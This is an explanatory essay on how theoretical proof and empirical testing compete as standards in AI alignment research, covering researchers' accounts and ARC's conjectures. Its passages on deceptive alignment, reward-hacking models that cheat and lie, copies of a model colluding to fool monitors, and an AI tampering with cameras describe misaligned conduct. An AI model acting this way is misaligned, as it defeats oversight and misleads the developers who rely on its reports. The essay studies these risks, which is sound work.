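# Proof and experiment in AI alignment research: where their standards conflict

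## What counts as a result in theory and in alignment practice

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including when those systems become more capable than the people who check them. Most alignment researchers come from machine learning, where researchers usually defend a method by running it and reporting how well it worked. A smaller number come from mathematics and from theoretical computer science, which uses proofs to establish what computers can and cannot do efficiently. In these fields, a result is a theorem, and an experiment is at most a hint about which theorem to try to prove.

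In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson called the field's recent progress amazing but "almost entirely empirical", with people trying things, seeing what works and writing papers with a lot of bar charts. He worries that methods supported only by experiments may fail against a system far more capable than any in those experiments.

Five researchers come up repeatedly in this debate. Aaronson worked on quantum computing for about 25 years, spent a two-year leave at OpenAI starting in 2022 and now runs a theory and alignment group at the University of Texas at Austin. Boaz Barak, a complexity theorist and cryptographer, divides his time between Harvard and alignment work at OpenAI. Paul Christiano came from Berkeley's theory group and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He founded and still leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory nonprofit,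 and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written about the obstacles ARC's programme faces. Geoffrey Irving has done both theory and experiments, at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit he cofounded.

### The parts of a theorem

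A theorem has a formal model, assumptions and a conclusion. The model is a mathematical object that represents part of the world, and the assumptions are conditions on that object. The proof shows that the conclusion holds whenever the assumptions do.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot agrees to help when somebody asks for a weapon. Testers submit *n* randomly drawn requests of this kind and get no bad replies. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that all *n* requests pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−*pn*). If *p* is 3/*n* or higher, this probability is at most e^(−3), or about 5%, so statisticians quote 3/*n* as the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. After 3,000 requests with no bad replies, the upper bound is 0.1%.

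In the formal model, requests are random draws from one fixed distribution and every reply is either good or bad. Building this model required formalization, which means replacing an informal goal with a precise mathematical statement that someone can prove or refute. In this model, the goal "does not help people make weapons" became "a grader marks the reply as good". The assumptions are that the draws are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes. The conclusion concerns the failure rate on that one distribution.

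Now the company releases the chatbot. The testers wrote only in English, but a tenth of customers' requests are in Polish, and the chatbot gives a bad reply to one in five of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 2%, twenty times the ceiling. The proof is still correct, but the theorem doesn't apply to the customers' requests because they come from a different distribution than the testers' requests.

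### Worst-case, average-case and asymptotic results

Even if the failure rate on the testers' own distribution is at most 0.1%, one particular request could still fail every time. Only a worst-case guarantee, meaning a proved statement that holds for every input, or every adversary, in a defined class, would rule this out. Cryptographers work to this standard because attackers search for an input that works instead of picking inputs at random.

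Worst-case statements can also be negative, and these may be more pessimistic than practice warrants. Aaronson gives the example of deciding whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method and most theorists believe none exists. It could still be easy for most of the networks anyone cares about. The simplex algorithm, which planners use to allocate resources under constraints, is the standard example of a gap between worst-case and practical performance. Its running time grows exponentially on contrived inputs, yet it has run quickly on real problems for decades. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the gap by proving that a little random noise in the input is enough to eliminate the bad cases.

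An average-case result holds for typical members of a stated distribution, with exceptions allowed. Aaronson and John Dunbar proved one about neural networks with random weights. Each unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. They asked when a random network's output on one input gives almost no information about its output on another. For networks exponentially wider than they are deep, they found that this happens if and only if the activation function averages to zero over a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) input.

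A short calculation shows why the average matters. Take ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its Gaussian average is 1/√(2π), about 0.40. Feed it two unrelated Gaussian inputs and the expected product of the two outputs is 0.40 squared, or 0.16, while the expected square of either output is 0.5. Two inputs with nothing in common thus leave the first layer with a similarity of about 0.32 on a scale where 1 means identical, and further layers push it higher, until the network computes nearly the same thing whatever goes in. Subtract the average from ReLU and the effect disappears. (Aaronson's write-up prints the constant as 1/√π, which is the average for a ReLU scaled up by √2.)

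The theorem is about typical networks with Gaussian weights, but training moves the weights away from random values. Aaronson acknowledges this. He and Dunbar wanted a setting in which one of Christiano's questions about random networks made sense, and he says explicitly that they have not answered it.

Their theorem is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as some size grows without limit. Its condition that a network be "exponentially wider than deep" is demanding. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. If the exponential had base 2, a network of that depth would need a width of about 8 × 10²⁸. An asymptotic result can therefore be true without constraining any model that somebody might build. For example, a proof might show that a model's failure rate is at most 100/√*n* after *n* training examples. This bound goes to zero as *n*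 grows, but at *n* = 10,000 it is still 100%. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it is correct but too weak to exclude anything.

### Empirical alignment practice

In empirical alignment practice, developers improve a model's behaviour by repeatedly training and measuring it, and they judge success by experiment. They first choose a behaviour, such as refusing to produce racist text, and collect examples of good and bad replies. They then train the model. A standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developers adjust the first model until its replies score well with the second. Next they evaluate the first model on prompts that were not used in training. Where it fails, they change the data or the algorithm and repeat the process.

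Irving described one turn of this loop in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist replies. The team also wanted it to write poetry, so they trained it on some. Sparrow still avoided racism when answering factual questions, but it would write horrible racist verse when asked for a poem. As in the example of the Polish customer, good behaviour on one kind of request had not carried over to another, this time in a real system. Irving said the remedy is generally to change the algorithm or the data once you have seen the failure.

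He says the large AI companies now run a bigger version of the same loop. They train a model towards a generally good character, use models to help supervise model training, and monitor the results closely to catch and eliminate bad behaviour.

Empirical researchers find a method convincing when it lowers the failure rate on fresh prompts compared with the untreated model, and the rate stays low when colleagues try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Perhaps another team has also repeated the work on a larger model and seen the same drop. Nobody has to explain why the method works or define in advance the full set of prompts on which it should. A theorist will notice both omissions at once. But the loop turned up Sparrow's racist poetry without anyone having to anticipate it, which a theorem about factual questions would not have done.

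For most of the field's history nobody could work like this, because there was no suitable system to test. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, given in November 2022, Aaronson said this had changed in the previous three years. He thought GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E did not themselves endanger the world, but researchers could release them, watch what happened, and test whether a safeguard worked. Irving thinks the companies trust experiments because experiments have worked for decades in machine learning, first in making models more capable and more recently, to a degree, in everyday safety. He adds that the companies might be right.

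### Deceptive alignment

The company in the example missed its Polish customers by accident. The same gap is not accidental in deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during tests because they are tests and would behave differently later. Aaronson's 2023 talk slides, *Reform AI Alignment*, listed deceptive alignment among the biggest worries in the field.

The 3/*n* calculation fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and more testing cannot fix this. Suppose that something about a prompt, perhaps an artificial layout, reveals that it is a test, and that the model behaves well whenever it notices. Its failure rate under test is then zero, but its failure rate in use could be anything, and three million clean prompts leave that rate as uncertain as three thousand did. Aaronson describes the difficulty in terms of motive. Any model that a reputable company releases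 will already have professed, in testing, to be helpful and harmless, and a sincere model would give the same answers as one that is biding its time.

In his slides, Aaronson reduces this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so the observations give no basis for choosing which rule to project into 2030. Similarly, observations made during tests cannot distinguish "behaves well" from "behaves well while under test". The mathematical theory of learning from the 1980s does not help, because it assumes that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Aaronson suggested sparsity as a research direction. His guess is that the answer lies in a preference for rules that depend on few things ("green" does not depend on the date), which the design of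 neural networks and some training techniques already encourage.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Aaronson said he expected AI's ability to deceive to develop gradually, like other abilities, so that researchers would see clumsy attempts before skilled ones. He gave the example of a GPT model that somebody had asked to write a sorting program with a hidden quirk in how it treated the number five. The model put the quirk under a condition that it labelled "not five" but that checked for five. If deception does develop gradually, experimenters can study it as it develops.

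Clumsy attempts have come first, which supports his forecast, but penalising them has had mixed results. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that when developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In those cases, finding failures and training them away has removed only the failures that developers could see.

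### Aaronson's two-source criterion

The same slides contain a standard for judging both camps. Aaronson wrote that to make progress in science, you generally want at least empirical data or a clear mathematical theory, because either one is "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong".

Aaronson explained the idea to Filan using two fields he knows. Quantum computing went for decades without machines large enough to interest a theorist, but it prospered because physicists and computer scientists had defined exactly what a quantum computer would be and could prove theorems about it. Deep learning, the technique behind current AI, has had an enormous supply of data but almost no theory to explain its successes. Alignment for a long time had neither theory nor data, and Aaronson kept his distance because, as he explained in his 2022 lecture, researchers with nothing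 outside to correct them risk working on whatever the influential people in the field call important.

He has had to correct his own views in this way. He told the same audience that he used to hear the futurist Ray Kurzweil argue that AI would arrive more or less by itself once computers were fast enough, and thought it was the stupidest thesis he had ever heard. After seeing what language models could do at scale, he conceded that Kurzweil had been far more right than most people expected.

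Theorists and experimenters mostly accept the criterion, but they disagree over which of the two sources is available for the systems that worry them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei, then a colleague at OpenAI and now head of the AI company Anthropic, argued about this at a blackboard in 2018 or 2019. Amodei argued that if you train a model on good behaviour and scale it up, the good behaviour will generalise. Irving expected some kind of shift as models pass from below human ability to well above it, and all the data come from before that shift. On Amodei's view, the experiments already test the right thing, whereas on Irving's, a researcher has to find a stand-in for the future system: the most advanced model that exists today, a small experiment built to reproduce one specific obstacle, or a mathematical model on paper.

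The paper version also has gaps. Aaronson conceded in 2025 that theorists have no theorems that settle much about how a model will act on prompts unlike those in its training, which is the case that matters for deceptive alignment. Irving, who is building an organisation around a bet on theory, said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that having models help supervise their own training would still work at superhuman ability.

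## What theorists report after joining safety teams

Theorists who have written about moving into alignment say they struggled to find a question that a proof could answer and whose answer would matter to someone building AI systems. They rarely complain that experimenters ignored their proofs.

### Aaronson's search for problems

In his June 2022 blog post *OpenAI!*, Aaronson announced a one-year leave to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. He asked what, if anything, computational complexity (the study of how much time and memory problems require) could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want, and admitted that he didn't know. When readers of his blog had earlier asked what it would take to bring him into the field, he replied that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that somebody might answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He explained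 that he had a terrible record of working on things just because he felt he should. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

Aaronson accepted before he had settled on such a question. He spent a week meeting safety researchers around San Francisco and found them more enthusiastic about complexity theory than he was. They asked whether famous theorems about how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover would help people check a powerful AI. He answered that they might, on some level, with more work. He credited much of this enthusiasm to Christiano, his former undergraduate student at MIT.

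He came away with three possible projects. One was a theory of how much a learner can find out when a single wrong query might kill it. Another was to define what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output and work out how hard it is to find one. The third was to consider how weaker agents might verify the behaviour of stronger ones.

By October 2025, when Aaronson gave his talk, his one-year leave had become two years and he had a three-year grant to build his group in Texas. He told the audience that his central difficulty had been finding good problems. He still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do, so he offered "a collection of vignettes" instead. The vignettes did not include learning in dangerous environments. The question about explanations had been narrowed to two questions, both from ARC researchers, and he was still hoping for something exciting on verification.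 His best-known result, a method for watermarking AI-written text, had not been on the 2022 list.

One of the ARC questions shows what Aaronson means by a vignette. Researchers who want to understand a trained network usually study its weights. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, asked how much it would help to have the whole training process too, and whether a short digest of it would help just as much. Aaronson restates this without mentioning neural networks. A function *f* turns a long input *x* (the training data) into a short output *f*(*x*) (the model). Some facts about the output may be easy to compute from *x* but infeasible to compute from *f*(*x*) alone. He asks whether there is always a digest of *x*, roughly as short as the output and quick to produce, that makes those facts easy to compute.

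Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on the mathematics of RSA encryption. Let *f*(*x*) be the remainder when *bˣ* is divided by *N*, where *N* is the product of two large primes. We want the remainders when *cˣ* is divided by *N*, for other numbers *c* that share no factor with *N*. A short digest exists. If *N* is 15 and *x* is 27, the digest is 3, the remainder when 27 is divided by 8. Someone who knows only the 3 can compute 7³ instead of 7²⁷, since both leave a remainder of 13 when divided by 15. But the 8 comes from the prime factors of 15, as (3 − 1) × (5 − 1), and when *N* has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to factor it on an ordinary computer. Aaronson sees no way to compute a suitable digest without those factors.

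A proof that this function has no quick digest would be a respectable worst-case result in complexity theory, but it would cover only one function, which a cryptographer designed to be difficult. It would not settle whether the training of a real network has a usable digest.

Aaronson has responded to the shortage of problems by asking alignment researchers to email him anything that looks like a theory question. He said his group would like to be a "theory consulting shop" for them. This arrangement suits him as a tenured professor, because he had plenty of other work if the alignment problems came to nothing. In 2022 he planned to keep 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students, and to return to full-time teaching afterwards.

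### Matolcsi's fifteen months at ARC

David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and he later wrote that he had been very sceptical of its agenda from the beginning. ARC wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks in a mathematical language that a computer can use, even if no human can follow the explanation.

Matolcsi told himself that he should stay a little longer, because either ARC would convince him or he would show that the plan could not work and free some clever people to do something else. He thinks this was somewhat reasonable at first. After half a year, however, he was repeating the same arguments with Christiano and Mark Xu, the two people who thought most about the overall plan, and neither side could convince the other. Eight months in, two friends visited him in California and noticed that he changed the subject whenever they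 asked about his research, but he stayed for another seven months.

He blames this largely on cowardice. He considered mathematics his main skill, was by his own account very bad at coding, and thought the few other places where a mathematician could work on AI safety looked even less promising than ARC. His fear proved unfounded when he finally applied elsewhere and got offers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. He took the job at the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on AI models.

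Matolcsi describes struggling to explain ARC's work to friends. One of ARC's aims was to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. A friend would ask whether this meant working out the chance that ChatGPT says a particular word after a hundred words of reasoning, which sounded clearly impossible. Matolcsi would reply that ARC only wanted to estimate such chances as well as the model itself knows them. When the friend asked what that meant, he had no answer. Conversations about ARC's other aims ended the same way, usually within minutes. He says he spent most of his time at ARC asking Christiano and Xu versions of these questions. They always answered kindly, and their answers sounded convincing until he went back to his room to think them through.

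Shortly after joining ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write public explanations of its plans, but he kept putting it off because he could never describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He published his account, with objections, only after leaving. He mainly objected that ARC could not say which of a model's behaviors need explaining and which are brute facts picked up from its data. An ARC researcher replied in the comments and, after thinking it over, conceded that no realistic application could avoid this question, which is a larger concession than any Matolcsi reports winning in person.

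Matolcsi had concluded that either ARC's direction was fundamentally unsound or he was still misunderstanding some of the very basics. Another colleague, who had taken part in the discussions, disagreed and thought that any misunderstanding would be about "finer details". In the colleague's view, the objections were several layers deep in the argument, and nobody could tell whether they were fatal without examining them closely. The colleague took no position on whether they were. Matolcsi answered that if friends with no background could reach the objections in a few minutes, they were objections to the basics.

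He has a point, since someone with a finished theory can say at once what its terms mean. People working on unfinished theories often can't, yet some of those theories turn out well. Mathematicians used calculus for about 150 years before anyone gave a rigorous definition of a limit. But they could check its answers against the motion of the planets, and Matolcsi had nothing comparable. By Aaronson's criterion, he had neither data nor a clear enough theory to find out whether the plan was wrong.

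He reports no clash with experimenters. Christiano and Xu are theorists too, and he describes ARC's day-to-day projects as largely empirical by the time he wrote. As a mathematician, he missed having definitions. He says ARC was a very good workplace, his colleagues were kind and receptive to his doubts, and he enjoyed the job apart from the guilt of thinking his work was useless. He does not accuse those who stayed of cowardice, because they may rate ARC's chances higher than he does.

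### A goal that ARC could miss

Neyman's report from the same organisation is much more positive. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), he wrote that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since he first came as an intern in 2022. Matolcsi left in January 2025, so they are mostly describing different periods and both could be right.

Neyman credits a more specific goal, which is to beat random sampling at predicting what a neural network will output. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, as the chatbot testers did with their 3,000 requests. With *k* inputs, the expected squared error of that average is the variance of the output divided by *k*. If a network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 1/4, and 10,000 runs typically give an error of about half a percentage point. ARC wants a mechanistic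 estimate, one computed from the network's weights without running it on sample inputs, that is at least as accurate as those 10,000 runs and takes about as long.

Two people who disagree about ARC can now run both methods on a network whose true average they know and see which comes closer. Nobody could run such a test for the aim of estimating probabilities as well as the model does.

Stating the goal precisely also exposed a mistake. ARC gives its estimator a short explanation of the network's structure, and under the first version of the goal, this explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore changed the goal so that the estimator has to do well on questions chosen at random, because there are too many possible questions for a short explanation to contain all the answers. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although Neyman says its researchers have strong enough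 opinions about the word to guide their work.

Neyman's assessment of ARC's progress appears in a post that also invites readers to apply for jobs there. Christiano, who has returned to ARC after a time away, agrees with him. In 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions, and that they were bolder and easier to prove wrong.

### Barak and Tsimerman on working inside a lab

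A measurable goal may matter especially to people who come from mathematics. In *Math after AI*, Barak (2026) suggests that mathematicians prize solving open problems partly because it is the easiest way to verify that someone has done something new and interesting. A mathematician who moves into alignment loses this check, and a contest with random sampling restores some of it.

Boaz Barak joined OpenAI's alignment team in January 2024, according to his Wikipedia article. He says that for a very long time before that, his favourite activity was to sit with a blank sheet of paper and think about mathematical questions. But he does not treat theorem-proving as the essence of mathematics, because for much of its history people cared more about calculating and solving problems than about rigour. He adds that we remember Euclid and al-Khwarizmi less for discoveries than for organising what others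 had found. He was writing about the effect of AI on mathematics, so his remarks are only indirect evidence of how he experienced his own move.

Barak is more direct about what a researcher gains inside a company. In an online discussion, he borrowed a distinction from reinforcement learning, where a system can learn either from the results of its own actions or from a record of another's. He argued that someone with access to all of a lab's internal information would still learn less than someone who could run experiments there or question the people who had run them. He also urged people to choose jobs where they make a measurable difference within a few years, because the future beyond that is extremely uncertain. By that standard, Matolcsi should have left ARC much sooner, and there seems to have been little reason to found it.

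Barak's theoretical training still shows in how he argues. Developers often have one copy of a model monitor another, though he admits that as a professor he would never let a student supervise a twin brother's exam. He thinks the method works with current models because each copy basically follows its own prompt, whether it is told to act or to report on the copy that acts. A developer who wants more certainty can add monitors and vary their prompts. If each monitor misses a bad action one time in ten, and the misses are independent, three monitors will all miss it one time in a thousand. Theorists use the same kind of repetition to reduce the error of randomised algorithms.

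The calculation fails if the copies share a goal of their own. In that case, as Barak says, a hundred monitors and the agent they watch could all agree on what to report. Copies of one model may also share blind spots without colluding, so the true figure is probably between one in ten and one in a thousand. Since no theorem shows that the copies won't collude, Barak infers it from how current models behave, and he wants developers to keep running evaluations in case that behavior changes. He does not present this mixture of proof-style reasoning and observation as a source of friction.

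Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, at first agreed with him about where to work. In July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, and announced that he would join OpenAI to work on safety. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he thought the best place for this work was inside a machine learning lab. By September he had changed his plans. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that he founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. The institute is hiring dozens of theorists and starts its first research semester in January 2027. It will bypass academic peer review to publish quickly, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

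Tsimerman can describe what a theorist expects to find on a safety team, but not yet what working on one is like. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026) reports his summary of current practice: developers ask the model to be nice, check whether it is, and more or less stop there if it stays nice for long enough. This describes the weakness that a deceptive model would exploit, though it is unfair to the people who spend their days trying to break models. He would like stricter tests under controlled conditions, in which a model cannot carry out certain operations until some other condition holds. That proposal is not a theorem either, and he concedes that it is much easier to say than to do.

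### How much weight the accounts can bear

Leaving Tsimerman aside, these reports come from four people. Two of them worked at ARC, which is not a typical safety organisation. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls its reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. A mathematician who works with engineers at a large company may never have Matolcsi's problem, or may have a quite different one.

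The four accounts are not independent either. Christiano was Aaronson's student and later argued with Matolcsi about ARC's plans. Neyman, a friend and collaborator of Aaronson's, gave him the digest problem, and Aaronson calls Barak an old friend. Even Tsimerman, the newcomer, shares a funder with Aaronson. Coefficient Giving pays for Aaronson's group and supplied the first ten million dollars for Tsimerman's institute. If several of these people say that good problems are hard to find, they may partly be repeating one another.

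These accounts also come only from people who chose to write them. A theorist who is content proving small, useful results on a safety team has little reason to blog about it. Mathematicians who looked at alignment, found no problem they liked and returned to their old fields are missing too. Some of the writers were also recruiting. Aaronson opened his talk with a call for doctoral students, Neyman's post advertises jobs at ARC, and Matolcsi has encouraged readers to apply to the AI Office, where he now works.

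Matolcsi reports that he enjoys regulatory enforcement more than any of his earlier roles, including mathematical research, so some of his unhappiness at ARC may have come from research itself. He also believes that most researchers who study the insides of neural networks have no specific path from their work to solving alignment. If so, theorists are not alone in lacking one, and ARC at least had a plan that people could criticise.

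The accounts are still good evidence that particular difficulties occur. An accomplished complexity theorist can spend three years in the field without a systematic idea of what his discipline should do there, and a mathematician can spend fifteen months on a research plan without learning whether it makes sense. The accounts are weak evidence of how common such difficulties are, and weaker evidence of whether the plan was sound. Matolcsi believed his colleagues gave ARC's ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. He agrees that those odds would make the work clearly worthwhile, but his own estimate was much lower. Under either estimate, fifteen months of work would most likely end without success, so his frustration doesn't show which estimate was right.

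## Problems formalized so that they can be solved

Matolcsi and his colleagues were arguing about a series of simplifications that starts with an AI system nobody can trust and ends with a question about random circuits. At each step, ARC's researchers replaced a question with one they had more hope of answering, and lost part of the original problem.

### From a guarded diamond to an explanation

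Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report information it has when nobody can check the report. ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which its owners can see only through cameras. The AI might protect the diamond, or it might let a thief take it and tamper with the cameras so they keep showing a diamond. The cameras show the same picture either way, but the AI planned the actions and has the information that separates the two cases.

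Suppose the owners train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" and reward it when its answer matches what they believe from watching the cameras. As long as the cameras are accurate, an AI that reports what it knows and an AI that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe both get full marks. When the cameras are wrong, only the honest AI loses marks, so the training favours the one that repeats the owners' mistake.

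"Knows" has no mathematical definition here, so ARC asked instead why a behaviour occurs. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* sets out three steps: define precisely what an explanation is, find explanations for the model's important behaviours, and check whether a new instance of a behaviour has the same explanation. In the vault example, the cameras show a diamond during training because there is a diamond. If a later action produces the same picture but that explanation no longer accounts for it, the picture is flagged as an anomaly. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

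ARC expected the search for explanations to be the riskiest part, but work on the alarm has gone no better. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher speaking only for himself admits that he cannot begin to say how the alarm would work. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside. So even a complete theory of explanations would not give the owners a way to apply it to the diamond.

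### Arguments weaker than proofs

A heuristic explanation is a structured argument, weaker than a proof, for why a computation behaves as it does. Mathematicians have long used such arguments informally. One example supports the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number *N*, about one number in ln *N* is prime. If *n* being prime were independent of *n* + 2 being prime, about one number in (ln *N*)² would start a pair. The sum of these chances over all numbers is infinite, so the pairs should never run out. Correcting for small divisors changes the rate but not the conclusion. Mathematicians find this argument convincing, though nobody has proved the conjecture.

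The mathematical language ARC wants would have to express arguments of this kind. Matolcsi thinks such a language would be a revolutionary achievement in mathematics, and he was frightened by the prospect of having to create it. By the time he wrote, ARC had given the general project lower priority to focus on neural networks.

The language would be of little use if many facts had no explanation. ARC's reason for thinking that they have one is the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but if 3 turned out to make up 11% of it, mathematicians would expect someone to find out why. ARC adds that the explanation, in the right language, should not be much longer than the statement it explains.

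Matolcsi's most worrying potential counterexample is the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. A simple probability estimate makes this look like a coincidence. If you treat the pairs of rows in a random 16-by-16 grid as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among all possible grids of that size is about 0.00000002. But there is a simple reason that one exists. You can build it by arranging four copies of an 8-by-8 Hadamard matrix in a square and flipping the signs in one of them. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but no known construction of this sort covers every multiple of four. ARC therefore has to believe that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple explanation.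 Matolcsi finds this an awkward belief to base an alignment agenda on.

### The conjecture about reversible circuits

To argue about the principle, ARC needed a setting in which "coincidence" and "reason" were defined. Neyman describes the search for one in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). ARC settled on circuits, in which simple gates turn strings of 0s and 1s into other strings. At first, ARC defined the coincidence as a circuit with one output bit giving a 1 on every input, and conjectured that a fast program could recognise such circuits given a short explanation.

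That version had two faults. Many deep random circuits compute a constant, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is not surprising. ARC therefore switched to reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A program could also do without the explanation by trying a few random inputs, so ARC chose a property that a few random inputs would not reveal.

The final conjecture concerns a reversible circuit *C* that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. Let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a verifier *V*, which receives *C* and an advice string π and runs in polynomial time (meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size), such that:

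- for every *C* with the property *P*(*C*), some π of length polynomial in the size of *C* makes *V* accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no such π exists.

With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings like a random permutation, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand of them should do so. The chance that none do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, and for general *n* it is about e^(−2ⁿ). Some circuits have the property anyway, such as one that flips every bit and so turns an ending of zeros into an ending of ones. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has the property, there is some kind of reason that can be identified by a short string.

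Accepting an explanation is weaker than accepting a proof. A circuit might leave the first *n* bits alone and thoroughly scramble the other 2*n*. For *n* = 10, the scrambled part receives only 1,024 strings that end in ten zeros, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so there are no hits about 37% of the time. *V* has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and the untouched bits may be the only structure π can describe. If so, *V* will also accept many similar circuits that lack the property.

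This tolerance for error makes the conjecture believable. With 100% in place of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Informally, NP = coNP means that whenever a short certificate can show that a certain kind of input exists, a short certificate can also show when none exists. The exact figure may matter less than it seems, because *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

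The formalization produced a precise conjecture, but ARC does not expect anyone to prove it. Neyman thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. Somebody might still find a verifier that appears to work. A refutation could be more useful. Neyman writes that it might make ARC give up its belief that neural networks are explainable and look for another research direction.

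The conjecture also doesn't cover how to find π. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. A scrambled circuit would not refute the conjecture, because π could contain the original circuit and the random choices used to scramble it. But someone who had only the scrambled version might have no practical way to find that π. ARC hopes to get around this by watching a network throughout its training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. In one version of ARC's newer goal, the program that builds the explanation gets about as much computing time as the training.

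### The same question about neural networks

Reversible circuits may behave very differently from neural networks, so Christiano's question also has a network version. As Aaronson states it, a network *C* takes 2*n* bits and returns *n* real numbers. The task is to tell whether the weights are independent draws from a standard Gaussian or *C*(*x*) has at least one positive entry for every input *x*. An output with only negative entries represents a catastrophe.

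Anyone who finds a catastrophic input can prove that one exists by showing it. Christiano conjectures that there is also a short witness that would establish, with about 99% confidence, that the network has no catastrophic input and is not simply random. Aaronson is sceptical because he suspects that networks which meet this unlikely condition might typically do so "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He likes the question because researchers would learn something from either answer about how much they can learn from a network's weights.

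But random networks can collapse towards a constant just as random circuits do, and the question then makes no sense. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when this happens. To avoid it, the activation function σ has to be nonlinear and meet the zero-average condition described earlier:

E[σ(*z*)] = 0, where *z* ~ N(0, 1).

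The proof follows the correlation between two inputs through the layers. Dunbar and Aaronson write σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian, with coefficients *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. If two signals enter a layer of a very wide network with correlation *k*, they leave it with correlation

*c*(*k*) = (*a*₀² + *a*₁²*k* + 2*a*₂²*k*² + 6*a*₃²*k*³ + …) / E[σ(*z*)²].

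The coefficient *a*₀ is the mean of σ. If it isn't zero, *c*(0) is positive, so uncorrelated signals become correlated, and the correlation settles above zero however deep the network gets. If *a*₀ is zero, *c*(0) = 0. Because the curve bends upwards between 0 and 1, any correlation in that range shrinks at every layer. Negative correlations above −1 also decay to zero.

If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5, three successive layers of plain ReLU raise it to 0.61, 0.68 and then 0.74, and it approaches 1 as more layers are added. With ReLU shifted to have zero mean, the correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and then 0.29, and approaches 0.

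The shift is 1/√(2π), as before. Dunbar and Aaronson's normalization doesn't change it, because their *z* has variance 1 and the factor that keeps signals from shrinking is in the weights. The 1/√π in Aaronson's write-up would leave a mean of about −0.17 and fail the condition. Aaronson also writes that the usual sigmoid function qualifies, but the function in the paper is tanh, which is symmetric about zero. The logistic function, often called the sigmoid, is always positive and has a mean of one half.

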